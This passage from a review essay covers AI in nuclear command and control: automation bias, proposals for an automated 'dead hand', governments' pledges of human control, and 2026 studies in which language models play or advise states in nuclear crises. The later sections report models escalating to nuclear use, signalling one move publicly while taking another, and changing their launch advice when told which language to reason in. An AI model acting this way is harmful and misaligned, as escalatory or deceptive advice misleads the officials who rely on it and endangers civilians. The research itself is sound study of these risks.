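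The closest military evidence comes from the American Patriot air-defence system. Early in the 2003 Iraq war, its operators shot down two friendly aircraft. They had the final say over firing but accepted the automated system's incorrect identification. They had only seconds to decide and feared an incoming missile, so their situation was closer to a nuclear alert than the flight simulator was. Army investigators found a culture of trusting the system without question, and Patriot crews have since trained on similar cases.

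People can also trust machines too little. Other experiments that Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green cite found that people preferred human forecasters to an algorithm even after watching the algorithm do better, and lost confidence in it faster than in a human after a mistake. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (*International Studies Quarterly*, 2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn examined both tendencies by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a human analyst or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to trust it too much, and the bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

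If that pattern holds for officers, a short course on AI might be worse than none. But the participants were members of the public who faced no consequences for being wrong, and the study measured how they used advice on aircraft, not on nuclear attack. The study is stronger evidence that trust depends on knowledge than it is of how much a warning officer would trust a particular system.

Petrov's case shows that human review worked once, though it is often told as proof that such review works in general. The system was new, he had reason to distrust it, and its report of only five missiles was strange. He would have found it harder to doubt a report of several hundred missiles from a system that had been right for years. Horowitz and his co-authors warn that a system's good performance in peacetime may give leaders unjustified confidence in it, because peacetime cannot test how it would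 perform in a crisis.

### From support to delegation

*Delegating strategic decision-making to machines* (Johnson 2020) is the fullest journal treatment of these worries. The *Journal of Strategic Studies* published it online in 2020 and in an issue in 2022. Johnson says nuclear states generally agree that they should not hand launch decisions to machines, but he argues that they may do so gradually without meaning to. A program that only supports decisions still shapes what commanders see, how urgent it looks and which options they consider, which blurs the line between supporting a decision and making one.

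Johnson next argues that people are slow to trust a machine, but that their trust grows as it proves reliable and can outlast evidence that it is wrong. Like Geist and Lohn, he expects commanders to defer more to AI once it plays war games as well as people do. He also draws on experiments in which people harmed others on the orders of an authority figure, and suggests that officers might come to see a superior program as an authority. Other studies found that people treat computers that share their tasks as teammates, and that people make less effort in a team than alone. On this reasoning, a person and a computer working together can do worse than one working alone if each relies on the other.

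A government in a crisis often tries to look ready to fight while also showing that it wants a way out. Johnson thinks a program that pursues fixed goals would be bad at reading these mixed signals, especially signs of de-escalation, and might send signals that its own commanders did not intend. Leaders who believed that AI could predict an enemy's behaviour might also lose the uncertainty that makes them cautious. Johnson was writing about game-playing systems and sensor software. Language models, which can at least discuss an enemy's motives, have since become candidates for the adviser's role.

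The article also contains an early version of Johnson's warning about disinformation from third parties. In his example, someone plants false satellite images of one state's launchers in an open online database during a crisis, and the other state escalates because it cannot check them in time. Johnson admits that the outcome could differ, for instance if one government convinced the other through a private channel that the images were false. Disinformation of this kind has been used. In 2017, American service members and their families in South Korea received fake phone and social-media messages ordering them to evacuate.

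Johnson also lists ways AI could make nuclear forces safer. It could protect command networks from cyberattack, keep messages flowing when satellites fail, improve warning, and take over repetitive tasks in which tired people make mistakes. He accepts that it might give commanders more time in a crisis.

Johnson's conclusion is weaker in the published abstract than in the accepted manuscript. In the manuscript's abstract he writes that AI decision support "will be fundamentally destabilizing", and adds in a separate sentence the case in which planners treat it as a cure for human failings. The published abstract combines the two, so that support tools are destabilising only if planners see them that way. His evidence supports only the conditional version, since he shows how people could come to rely too much on machines, but not that nuclear staffs are doing so. That version also suggests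 training as a remedy, and Johnson cites research in which people trained on automation bias made fewer errors of some kinds.

### An American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), two American deterrence specialists, argued for more delegation in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, published on the website War on the Rocks in August. They reasoned that new Russian and Chinese weapons were taking away the time American leaders need to respond. They quoted an engineer who thought a hypersonic cruise missile might leave six minutes, compared with about 15 for a submarine-launched ballistic missile. Stealthy cruise missiles might arrive with little or no warning.

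They considered three responses that do not depend on AI. The United States could build forces that would survive a surprise attack, for instance by putting missiles on roads and railways. It could plan to strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent. Or it could station its own fast weapons near its rivals, so that they would face the same danger and negotiate. The fourth response was an AI system for nuclear command. The president would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack, and the system would detect an attack, choose among the approved responses and direct the forces. It would go further than Perimeter because it would assess the incoming threat itself.

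Lowther and McGiffin wrote that AI was "no panacea" and that their main concern was the loss of time, whichever remedy Washington chose. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) described their solution as giving AI control over the launch button. This fairly describes their fourth option but omits how tentatively they proposed it.

Within a month, O'Brien (2019) replied on the same website with *Whither Skynet*, which denied that warning time had shrunk. A hypersonic glide vehicle is slower than a ballistic missile over a long route, so it gives leaders more time, although they know less about where it will land. Russia's nuclear torpedo can reach harbours but not the headquarters of American nuclear forces in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired by submarines near Washington are a real danger, but the Soviet Union posed the same one. Arithmetic supports him on the six-minute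 weapon. At five times the speed of sound, a missile covers about 540 kilometres in six minutes, so the attacker would have to bring its launcher close to the target.

O'Brien also doubted that a machine could judge an attack. A program that plays Go always has the exact position of every stone, whereas a command system in wartime would be losing sensors and receiving false data. He saw more promise in AI that sorts intelligence. In 1962 American agencies held photographs of a Soviet cargo ship, the *Aleksandrovsk*, loading at a base known for storing nuclear warheads and later unloading in Cuba. Nobody connected the photographs until January 1963, after the crisis had ended. In the meantime, military leaders had planned to bomb and invade the island. Software that linked the photographs in time would have shown these leaders that the warheads were probably there.

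The false-alarm calculation is a further objection to letting an automatic system fire without human approval. At the error rate in the example, such a system would start a nuclear war by mistake after about 14 months on average. With two sensors whose errors were independent, the average would be more than 11,000 years. Supporters could answer the objection in principle, but they would have to prove that no fault, storm or hacker could affect both sensors, and they would discover a mistake in that proof only when the system fired.

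Lowther and McGiffin also conceded technical problems with their proposal. They wrote that a narrow program, which could choose among planned responses, would relieve the pressure only "to a small degree", and that a system able to learn and adapt would be far harder to build, because nuclear war offers no chance to practise. O'Brien suggested cheaper alternatives, including mobile command posts, a presidential aircraft that can refuel in flight, and sealed orders on missile submarines. Britain relies on such orders, handwritten by the prime minister, although a few missiles could destroy its capital. A country can therefore prepare for the loss of its leaders without automation, as long as its submarines survive.

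Lowther and McGiffin returned to the idea about five years later in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*. They cited China's nuclear expansion, Russia's threats during the war in Ukraine and its suspension of the New START treaty, and North Korea's growing arsenal. These developments make an attack more worrying, but they add little to the original argument about time because larger arsenals do not shorten missile flight times.

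Other writers have considered using automation to make threats. A later War on the Rocks article describes Perimeter as essentially defensive and warns that a state could use an automated system offensively, for instance by seizing territory and announcing that its machines would respond to any attempt to take it back. Such a threat is believable because no leader could lose his nerve. But it works only if the rival believes the system is real, and a state cannot easily display software in a crisis. Horowitz and his co-authors, borrowing an image from the strategist Herman Kahn, compare this to a game of Chicken in which a driver tears out his steering wheel but cannot throw it from the car, so the other driver does not know that he can no longer swerve.

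### Which states would take the risk?

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green had already argued in 2019 that governments unsure of their second-strike capability would take the most risks with automation. Nuclear organisations must always be able to fire when ordered and never fire otherwise, and safeguards against one failure tend to make the other more likely. A government that expects to lose its leaders and radio links in the first hour of an attack will put more weight on being able to fire, and automation seems to offer speed and certainty.

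In his summary for the Modern War Institute, Johnson argues that the type of government also matters. An authoritarian leader who fears a coup may prefer machines to officers, which leaves fewer people to trust. He expects democracies to be more reluctant, because they have public accountability and settled relations between soldiers and politicians. The Soviet Union, China and North Korea are authoritarian but have also feared for their forces, so these examples do not show which explanation is right. The coup argument has a weakness, because someone must still maintain the software, and a disloyal engineer could do more damage than a disloyal officer.

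The same authors considered uncrewed vehicles that carry nuclear weapons. Missiles already fly without a crew, but they do not go on patrol. An uncrewed bomber could circle for days near a rival's border with a nuclear weapon, and its operators could order a launch only through their link to it. Uncrewed aircraft are attractive because they can stay aloft longer than crewed ones. Crews of the American B-2 bomber have flown for at most about 40 hours, while uncrewed aircraft had already managed 80 by the time of the paper. Aircraft that stayed aloft would be hard to destroy in a first strike, and a government could also use them to signal resolve.

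Communication links fail, however. An American stealth drone came down in Iran in 2011 with its technology largely intact. An enemy or a third party might also hack an uncrewed bomber and take control of it, with no crew on board to disable the weapon. Cutting the link would keep out some hackers but would also prevent the owner from recalling the aircraft. In 2012 a Russian air force general suggested that Russia might field an uncrewed nuclear bomber in the 2040s. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who commanded American nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, said that he liked "the man in the loop" very much for nuclear missions.

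Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo, Status-6, comes closest to such a weapon. A Russian report claimed that it might use AI to evade submarine hunters, though an independent naval analyst expects it to use simple, reliable route planning. Horowitz and his co-authors found no evidence that it can choose its own targets, and they thought its effect on stability would be small because it can reach only the coast. They worried more about its slowness. At its reported top speed of 70 knots, it would need more than a day and a half to reach New York, so a war could end before it arrived.

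### Russian and American beliefs about each other's AI

Whether Russia automates further depends partly on what its leaders think the United States is doing. Anna Nadibaidze and Nicolò Miotto studied official statements from both countries in *The Impact of AI on Strategic Stability is What States Make of It* (2023). They argued that AI's effect on strategic stability depends on states' beliefs about a rival's intentions as well as on the technology. They found that each government described the other's military AI as a threat, in keeping with their general distrust.

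Official statements are a limited guide to planning, since they are also meant for foreign and domestic audiences. But the finding fits what little outsiders know of Russian practice. In 2014 Russia opened a national defence control centre in Moscow that combines information for conventional and nuclear operations, and the government was investing in AI partly to analyse the data. At the time, Russian officers were debating pre-emptive strikes and complaining of American superiority. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green saw a resemblance to the conditions that produced VRYAN. Johnson reports that Russian strategists drafting the country's military doctrine proposed treating an attack on warning systems as a sign of coming nuclear attack, but that the final text left this out. A program trained to follow that proposal would make the error Acton calls "misinterpreted warning" whenever an attack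 on warning systems had only a conventional purpose.

### What governments have promised

Since 2022 several nuclear powers have promised to keep people in control. The promises differ in how much of the process they cover.

| Date | Statement | What people are to control |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Working paper by the United States, Britain and France for the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference | All actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use |
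| October 2022 | US Nuclear Posture Review | All actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use |
| November 2024 | Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, meeting in Lima | The decision to use nuclear weapons |

In May 2024 an American official, Paul Dean, publicly urged China and Russia to match the commitment by the three Western powers. The Lima statement six months later brought in China, but in narrower terms. None of these texts is a treaty or provides for inspection. Inspection would be difficult anyway, because the same software can run with or without a person's approval, and a government could change the setting after the inspectors left.

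In late 2025, the United Nations General Assembly voted on a resolution about the risks of AI in nuclear command systems. More than 110 states voted for it, and fewer than ten, including the United States and Russia, voted against. The American vote suggests that the largest nuclear powers would rather make their own promises about human control than have other states define them. It does not show that Washington had abandoned human control, which US policy already required.

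A person can control the decision to launch without controlling the information behind it. One program could identify a launch, a second could combine it with other intelligence and give a 95 per cent chance of attack, and a third could rank the possible responses, with the president approving the one at the top. This would fully satisfy the Lima statement. It would satisfy the posture review only if a person took part in each critical step, and the review does not define "critical" or specify what the person must be able to do. The Patriot crews also took part. If the accounts that leave the launch to duty officers are right, even Perimeter would pass a test that required only that a person make the final decision.

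American practice is already moving towards a position between those readings. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that campaigns for nuclear restraint, collected the evidence in a July 2026 speech, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*. In October 2024 the commander of American nuclear forces said that advanced AI gave "decision advantage". His successor said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission, for analysing large streams of data. Neither said that AI takes part in launch decisions, and analysing data may mean nothing more dangerous than scheduling maintenance. Kimball worries that speed may weaken human oversight of both the plans and the decisions based on them.

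A more exact promise would specify the conditions that let a person disagree with the machine. Warning officers could see the sensor measurements, which Petrov did not see, as well as the program's conclusion. Exercises could include unannounced false alarms, and commanders could record how many the officers reject. That would replace the guess between 35 and 99 per cent with a measurement. *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), in the Arms Control Association's journal, calls more generally for agreements that turn the political principle into working safeguards.

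It is hard to show that articles in strategic studies journals shaped these commitments. The American preference for human control is much older. Lowther and McGiffin acknowledged that leaders had been reluctant since the 1950s to let early computer systems make launch decisions. General Rand stated the preference in 2016, before most of the articles appeared, and the three powers presented their working paper as continuing long-standing policy. There was at least one personal link, because Horowitz worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon from 2022. The posture review's concern with "informing" decisions also matches Johnson's warning about support tools, but officials who remembered the Patriot shootings could have reached it without reading him. The journals' influence is easier to see in the vocabulary of the debate, where "automation bias" has become a standard objection to the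 claim that keeping a human in the loop is enough.

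## What do simulated crises with language models show?

Geist and Lohn imagined a program that would advise leaders on whether to escalate, but in 2018 no program could discuss a crisis in ordinary words. A language model, which learns from vast amounts of text to write more of it, can read a description of a crisis, recommend a move and give reasons, so researchers can now test such an adviser. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues report in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will control decisions to use nuclear weapons, which would still allow a model to help draft the options.

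Two studies from 2024 began this line of work. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had five language models run fictional nations, with actions ranging from trade talks to cyberattacks and nuclear strikes. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated early on, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a US–China crisis that offered no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices changed with the scenario. Both papers appeared at computing conferences, but Jacquelyn Schneider, who had written for the 2019 special issue, co-authored both.

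The 2024 results are now mainly of historical interest. Rivera tested five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. The 2026 studies test successors such as GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4.

### A nuclear crisis as a game

Kenneth Payne, who doubted in *Survival* in 2018 that an algorithm could grasp the idea of "good enough", has since run a much longer simulation. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival states loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One state has better technology and 1,944 warheads, while the other has 347 warheads, a larger army and a leader whom the instructions describe as unpredictable. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

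Both sides move at the same time. Every turn, each model assesses the situation, forecasts its rival's next move, announces an intention and then chooses an action, which need not match the announcement. It has 30 options, described only in words, from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Territory shifts towards the side that acted more forcefully, and a lead of five points wins the game. Nuclear-level actions carry a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident that makes them one to three steps more severe, and only the side responsible knows it was an accident. Nine games could run for up to 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won.

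At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games. The table gives the share of each model's 14 games in which it reached each level.

| Model | Tactical use or higher | Threat to destroy cities or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The first column may slightly overstate actual use, because Payne's ladder ranks a threat against cities above a tactical strike. The last column covers three cases. Gemini chose all-out war once, on the fourth turn of a scenario about a feared first strike. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident raised the lower step it had chosen. With so few games, Claude's zero is compatible with a true rate as high as 19 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

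The models made no concessions in about 650 choices, although the ladder offers eight, from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest action they took, a return to pre-crisis positions, accounted for 7 per cent of choices. Payne suggests that training may have left the models able to escalate but not to give in, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

The rules of the game are a simpler explanation. A side that concedes while its rival does not loses territory, and there is no credit for avoiding a war. The scenarios also include warnings against weakness, and in one of them backing down would drive allies to the rival. Payne found that models usually pressed on when they were ahead instead of consolidating their gains. This fits his 2018 doubt about "good enough", but it is weak evidence for it because the rules reward pressing on.

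The game also leaves out much of what makes nuclear deterrence work. Mutual destruction occurs only if both sides choose all-out war in the same turn. The instructions describe forces that could survive an attack, but a strike that brings the attacker's lead to five points ends the game before the victim can retaliate. In the critical-risk example, this makes S, the loss from striking first, very small.

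The same problem affects the study's most striking result. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models and reached tactical nuclear use in only 17 per cent of its games. With a deadline, it reached that level every time and won six games out of eight. Payne thinks that training on human ratings gave the model a preference for restraint that pressure could overcome, though he says outsiders cannot prove it. But a player who is losing on the last turn has nothing to lose by escalating, so the model may have followed its incentives. Payne acknowledges that he cannot isolate the effect of the deadlines because they came with different scenarios. One of those scenarios included the line "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate".

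Payne also reports that mutual credibility sped up conflict, whereas deterrence theorists expect believable threats to make both sides careful. He bases this on a game in which two copies of Claude trusted each other's signals, reached the nuclear level by the fourth turn and finished in seven. Two copies of GPT-5.2, which opponents rated as equally credible, played a different scenario for 40 turns and never went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. Comparing two games cannot support a general finding, though the Claude game does show that credibility alone was not enough to prevent escalation. Payne's evidence on threats is broader, with opponents backing down after only 25 per cent of 268 nuclear-level actions.

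Payne anticipated the objection that the Cold War setting primed the models. He replied that models trained on human writing need a recognisable setting, that each model played both states, and that the same instructions produced very different behaviour. This is a good answer to the claim that the setting dictated the results, and it supports his finding that the models differ. It does not show that their overall level of violence would be the same under different rules, because all three played under the same ones.

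### The same models under other rules

Jensen and colleagues, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and the company Scale AI, tested models on short scenarios instead of in a simulated game. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, drawing partly on strategic studies research. About half concern escalation, and the rest concern arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. In the escalation scenarios, a model advises a real nuclear-armed state and chooses among no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use. Each of eight models from American and Chinese developers answered 9,514 versions of the questions five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

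Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its escalation answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8 to 22 per cent. The recommendations depended more on which state was acting than on the wording. The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when they advised North Korea and in 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because states have different doctrines. They also added sentences saying that national survival was at stake and that some officials favoured a strategic nuclear strike, which significantly raised the rate for three models, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

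Models received each escalation prompt five times, and a model gave the same answer every time for only 43 per cent of the prompts. For 24 per cent, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model recommended a nuclear threat 40 per cent of the time in a particular crisis, an officer who wanted support for a threat and asked three times would have a 78 per cent chance of getting it at least once.

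The fixed options limit what these figures show. One option is restraint and four involve threats or force. Jensen and colleagues defend this balance as reflecting the choices in military doctrine. They also reran a sample with "none of the above" added, and the models chose it in 19 per cent of escalation answers. Their reviewers could match most of the alternatives to an option on the original list, and only one alternative had a nuclear element. The format therefore probably did not hide many recommendations for nuclear use.

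Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested nine models on a single decision in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese. The model advises a state in the last round of a board game. The state's rival has no nuclear weapons, so launching wins at once and nobody can retaliate. The prompt includes nothing about civilians or morality. Touchent varied how far ahead or behind the state was and ran each combination 30 times.

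The language made a large difference for some models. When the state was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. When the sides were level, it launched in 93 per cent of the English runs and 17 per cent of the Japanese ones. When Gemini 3.1 Pro was winning, it launched in 53 per cent of the English runs and 13 per cent of the Japanese ones. Five other models, including GPT-5.2, showed no such effect, and most of them launched nearly every time in every language.

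Touchent next told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in. With an English prompt, the model launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. Without either instruction, the same prompt had led to launches in 40 per cent of runs, so a one-sentence instruction to reason in English, which did not mention nuclear weapons, raised the rate by 53 points.

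Touchent suggests that Japanese writing contains more of the human memory of nuclear war, but he could not inspect the training data. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, translated the prompts, and subtle changes in meaning could have caused part of the effect. Touchent replies that Gemini also showed the effect and did not translate the prompts. The test with an English prompt is a better reply, because changing only the reasoning language still cut the launch rate.

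All three studies tested GPT-5.2, which makes it possible to compare the tests themselves.

| Study | GPT-5.2's task | What nuclear use brought | How often it chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | Lead a state through a crisis | Territory, and possibly victory | Reached that level in 64% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Advise a state once | No stated outcome | Under 0.01% of escalation answers |
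| Touchent | Advise a state in the last round of a game | Certain victory | 100% of English runs |

A long game offers more chances to use a weapon than a single question does. But even a 6 per cent chance on each of 16 turns, enough to produce Payne's 64 per cent, is hundreds of times the rate in the benchmark. The difference most likely arises because the model responds to what the test rewards. Payne concluded that the nuclear taboo, the norm against using these weapons, did not restrain the models, while Jensen and colleagues found their results consistent with the taboo. Both conclusions depend on the test rather than on a fixed trait of the models.

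### Human comparisons and real systems

None of the 2026 studies has a human baseline, so they cannot show that models are more willing than people to use nuclear weapons. No leader has used one since 1945, but that record is not a baseline, because real leaders have not faced the rules of Payne's game. Students or officers playing it might also escalate, since they would know that nobody would die. Jensen and colleagues recommend collecting answers from many people, because experts disagree too much for a few of them to provide a fair comparison. This should be possible, since scholars have long surveyed the public about nuclear use, including in a 2013 study co-written by Daryl Press.

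The models' explanations are also hard to interpret. Payne collected about 780,000 words of them, full of references to credibility, resolve and escalation ladders, and he takes this as support for Schelling and other theorists. But the models were probably trained on Schelling, or on writers who quote him, so they may be repeating the theory. Payne himself says their abilities probably come partly from the strategic literature in their training data. He calls their deception spontaneous, although the game has them choose a public signal and a private action every turn.

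Payne also made each model write its assessment before its decision, so that the reasoning could not simply justify a choice already written. This helps, but GPT-5.2 often described its losing position accurately and then did little about it. Touchent found that Claude Sonnet launched in 1 of 13 runs when it used moral vocabulary in English and in 11 of 17 when it did not. He does not claim that the words caused the restraint, since the model produces its reasons and its decision together.

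*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), which tests models on the security dilemma, argues that such experiments are useful because other scholars can rerun the same prompts and inspect every answer, which is difficult with human subjects. The paper adds that they cannot replace history, formal theory or experiments with people.

The simulations differ considerably from military systems, because the researchers used commercially available models with no classified intelligence, planning staff or live sensors. Armed forces do use such models for other work. Jensen and colleagues cite the Pentagon's December 2025 launch of GenAI.mil, an AI platform, and a March 2026 *Washington Post* report whose headline called Claude "central" to the American campaign in Iran. They warn that a model with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the versions they tested.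 Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and defends his work as preparation for their use in analysis and crisis communication.

### What the journal articles predicted

The simulations do not test the arguments about exposed missiles and submarines, because no model had to find any. They also reveal little about shrinking decision time, because Payne's deadlines limit the number of turns, and a program does not get tired or panic when few are left. The accidents in his simulation produce unintended escalation, but he wrote them into the rules.

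These results bear more directly on the worries about AI advisers. Geist and Lohn feared that an enemy could change an AI's advice by feeding it misleading inputs. Touchent's results make this more plausible, because a change that altered no facts about the crisis reversed many recommendations. In the benchmark, however, alarming sentences moved the results by at most 8 points, and neither study included an enemy trying to manipulate the model.

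Johnson expected AI to misread mixed signals, and Payne's results partly support him. Claude forecast its rivals' actions fairly accurately, but the models failed badly when a restrained rival suddenly escalated. In one game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's repeated false alarms might hide a real strike, but still forecast only a threat. GPT-5.2's move then escalated to all-out nuclear war. Johnson also made the stronger claim that AI decision support would be fundamentally destabilising. The simulations don't clearly support this, because models recommended nuclear use almost never in one test and almost always in another.

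None of these three studies appeared in a strategic studies journal. Payne's and the benchmark came out as preprints, and Touchent's at a computing workshop on trustworthy language technology. The main worry in the journals was that people would trust AI advisers too much, but none of the studies includes a person receiving advice. A direct test would give officers the same crisis with and without a model's recommendation, make some of the recommendations bad, and count how often the officers followed them, as the 1999 experiment on automation bias did with students.

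## How well have the early articles aged?

Simulations with language models cannot show whether the journals' earlier warnings were right. Judging each warning fairly requires knowing what its author claimed, the time frame and conditions attached to the claim, and what would have proved it wrong. Few authors stated all of this, so some entries in the table below are inferences from their arguments.

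The table covers Altmann and Sauer on autonomous weapons, Lieber and Press on accuracy and sensors, Geist and Lohn's RAND paper, Michael Horowitz's 2019 article on speed, and two articles by James Johnson. Johnson's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in *Strategic Studies Quarterly* in 2020, examined what could happen if armed forces added AI to drone swarms and hypersonic missiles. His article on delegating decisions to machines appeared in print in 2022 but also dates from 2020, so he wrote both before ChatGPT existed.

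A claim is borne out if events since publication support it, and contradicted if they refute it. It is not yet testable if the date it gives has not arrived or its conditions have not been met, and untestable as written if no event could count against it.

| Work | Central claim | Time horizon | Conditions | What would have proved it wrong | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altmann and Sauer (2017) | Autonomous weapons speed up arms races and could start fighting that nobody intended | From the moment rivals deploy them | Both sides have such weapons and operate them close together in a crisis | Many close encounters between rival swarms without an unintended clash | Not yet testable |
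| Lieber and Press (2017) | Better accuracy and sensors make nuclear arsenals easier to destroy | Already under way in 2017 | States that hunt missiles stay ahead of states that hide them | Hiding improves faster than sensors do | Borne out for the trend in sensors; not yet testable for large, dispersed forces |
| Geist and Lohn (2018) | AI could upset nuclear stability, even if rivals only believe that it works | 2040 | AI keeps improving but still makes mistakes | AI stalls, or rivals learn of better trackers and change nothing | Not yet testable |
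| Horowitz (2019) | Very fast autonomous weapons could tempt a state to strike first, and conventional uses may be riskier than automated warning | No date | States fear losing a conventional war quickly | Rivals field such weapons and stay as cautious as before | Not yet testable |
| Johnson (2020) | AI in conventional weapons will make unintended nuclear escalation likelier | No date, and he does not assume early deployment | Rivals mix nuclear and conventional forces and compete hard enough to field unready systems | Nothing clear, since overrating and underrating the weapons both count as destabilising | Untestable as written |
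| Johnson (online 2020, printed 2022) | AI decision support destabilises if planners treat it as a cure for human error | No date | Planners rely on the tools too much | Nuclear staffs use the tools for years and keep rejecting bad advice | Not yet testable |

Events have neither confirmed nor refuted any of these claims about how a nuclear war might start. The only claim rated "borne out" is about sensors, and it comes from the article that mentions AI least.

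### Claims that are hard to grade

Lieber and Press's silo calculations describe weapons that already existed in 2017, so later events could not confirm them. Lieber and Press also forecast that sensors would keep improving and that the side searching for weapons would usually stay ahead of the side hiding them. Radar satellites have become cheap enough to buy in large numbers, which fits the first forecast. The second is harder to judge because it depends on decoys and disguises that governments keep secret until a war.

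The changing meaning of "AI" also makes the early articles hard to grade. In his 2026 article, Horowitz describes the "AI effect": people call a task AI until a computer can do it, then call it programming, as happened with checkers, chess and Go. A warning about AI can therefore come true through software that people no longer call AI. For example, software that combines radar images with intercepted radio signals to find a launcher would have counted as AI in 2017 but might be considered ordinary intelligence software in 2026.

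Johnson's 2020 article has the opposite problem, because it links AI to developments that have other causes. He concedes that faster warfare, shorter decision times and the mixing of nuclear and conventional systems "would have likely occurred whether AI were involved or not", and calls AI a force multiplier for these trends. If a war between China and the United States escalated, it would be hard to tell how much AI had contributed.

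The same article contains the clearest example of a claim that no event could refute. Johnson writes that a state's belief that its submarines are in danger is destabilising even if the drones cannot find them. He also writes that the consequences would be severe if an adversary underestimated accident-prone autonomous weapons. Better Chinese warning systems could reassure Beijing about its forces, or alarm it by detecting ambiguous American missiles sooner. Each effect is plausible, but Johnson gives no way to tell which is larger.

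Geist and Lohn looked ahead to 2040, and about a third of that time has passed, so some of their smaller predictions can already be checked. They thought steady progress, between the extremes of stagnation and superintelligence, was arguably the most plausible path, and they correctly expected firms and governments to keep funding it. The participants in their first workshop also assumed that AI would advance much faster than armed forces could buy new weapons. The rapid move of language models from laboratories into military staff work supports this assumption.

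Their forecast for military wargames also looks sound so far. In 2019, a year after the RAND paper, DeepMind's AlphaStar defeated one of the world's leading players of the computer game StarCraft. Johnson cautioned that success in a virtual world was unlikely to carry over to nuclear command, where events are partly random and the system is far more complex.

The RAND paper's central claim is harder to judge. Because belief alone can cause the damage, only evidence of what rival planners believed and what they changed as a result could support or undermine the claim. Governments keep both secret.

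In his article on delegation, Johnson predicted that authoritarian nuclear states would be readier than democracies to automate their forces. The best-documented use of AI around nuclear forces is American, but this is weak evidence against him because the United States publishes more than China or Russia, and its commanders have described data analysis, not automated launch. Johnson had found no unambiguous public evidence that China used AI in nuclear command or planned to do so soon. A fair test of his prediction needs comparable information about both kinds of government.

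The Iran war supports the premise that armed forces want speed, which Altmann and Sauer share with Horowitz's 2019 article. It does not show the operator disappearing, which is the next step in Altmann and Sauer's argument.

### Should anyone grade a warning as a forecast?

An author could object to judging the early articles by later events, because most of them make conditional claims. An engineer who says that a bridge will collapse under heavy lorries is not wrong if officials close the bridge. Altmann and Sauer wanted a ban, which would have prevented the encounters that could test their argument. Geist and Lohn wrote that they could not predict which of their scenarios, if any, would come to pass.

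The objection is sound where the only evidence is that no nuclear war has happened. Suppose that the yearly risk of nuclear war is 0.1 per cent if a warning is false and 0.3 per cent if it is true. The chance of nine peaceful years, roughly the time since 2017, is then

0.999⁹ ≈ 99.1 per cent if the warning is false, and 0.997⁹ ≈ 97.3 per cent if it is true.

Peace so far is less than 2 per cent more likely if the annual risk is 0.1 per cent than if it is 0.3 per cent, so it is almost no evidence for the lower figure. The peaceful record would favour the lower risk by 20 to 1 only after about 1,500 years, the value of n at which (0.999/0.997)ⁿ = 20.

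But the objection does not protect every claim. A conditional warning still implies certain consequences if its condition is met, and many of them would be visible long before a war. If fear for their launchers drives governments to launch on warning, analysts should see changes in exercises, alert levels and official doctrine. An author could name those signs in advance and say how long they should take to appear. None of the six works does this fully, though Geist and Lohn come closest, because they give a date and say that a threatened state would feel pressure to strike first or expand its arsenal.

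The wording of the claims also matters. Geist and Lohn wrote mostly about what AI "could" do. Johnson wrote in 2020 that AI-enhanced conventional weapons "will exacerbate the risk of inadvertent escalation", a forecast about risk with few conditions. The published abstract of his delegation article makes the danger depend on how planners see the tools, so the objection applies more to that article.

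Authors who use the objection also give up some credit. Anyone who says the warnings led governments to promise human control is assuming that governments would otherwise have handed over more control. That assumption is itself a forecast, so it needs evidence too.

### What the authors said later

Horowitz came closest to assessing the field himself. In spring 2026 he found logical arguments on both sides, and he doubted that anyone could yet make even a weak empirical claim. He suggested that each side could be right at a different time.

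His explanation turns on the gap between how well a technology works and how well people think it works. He divides the life of a technology into three stages:

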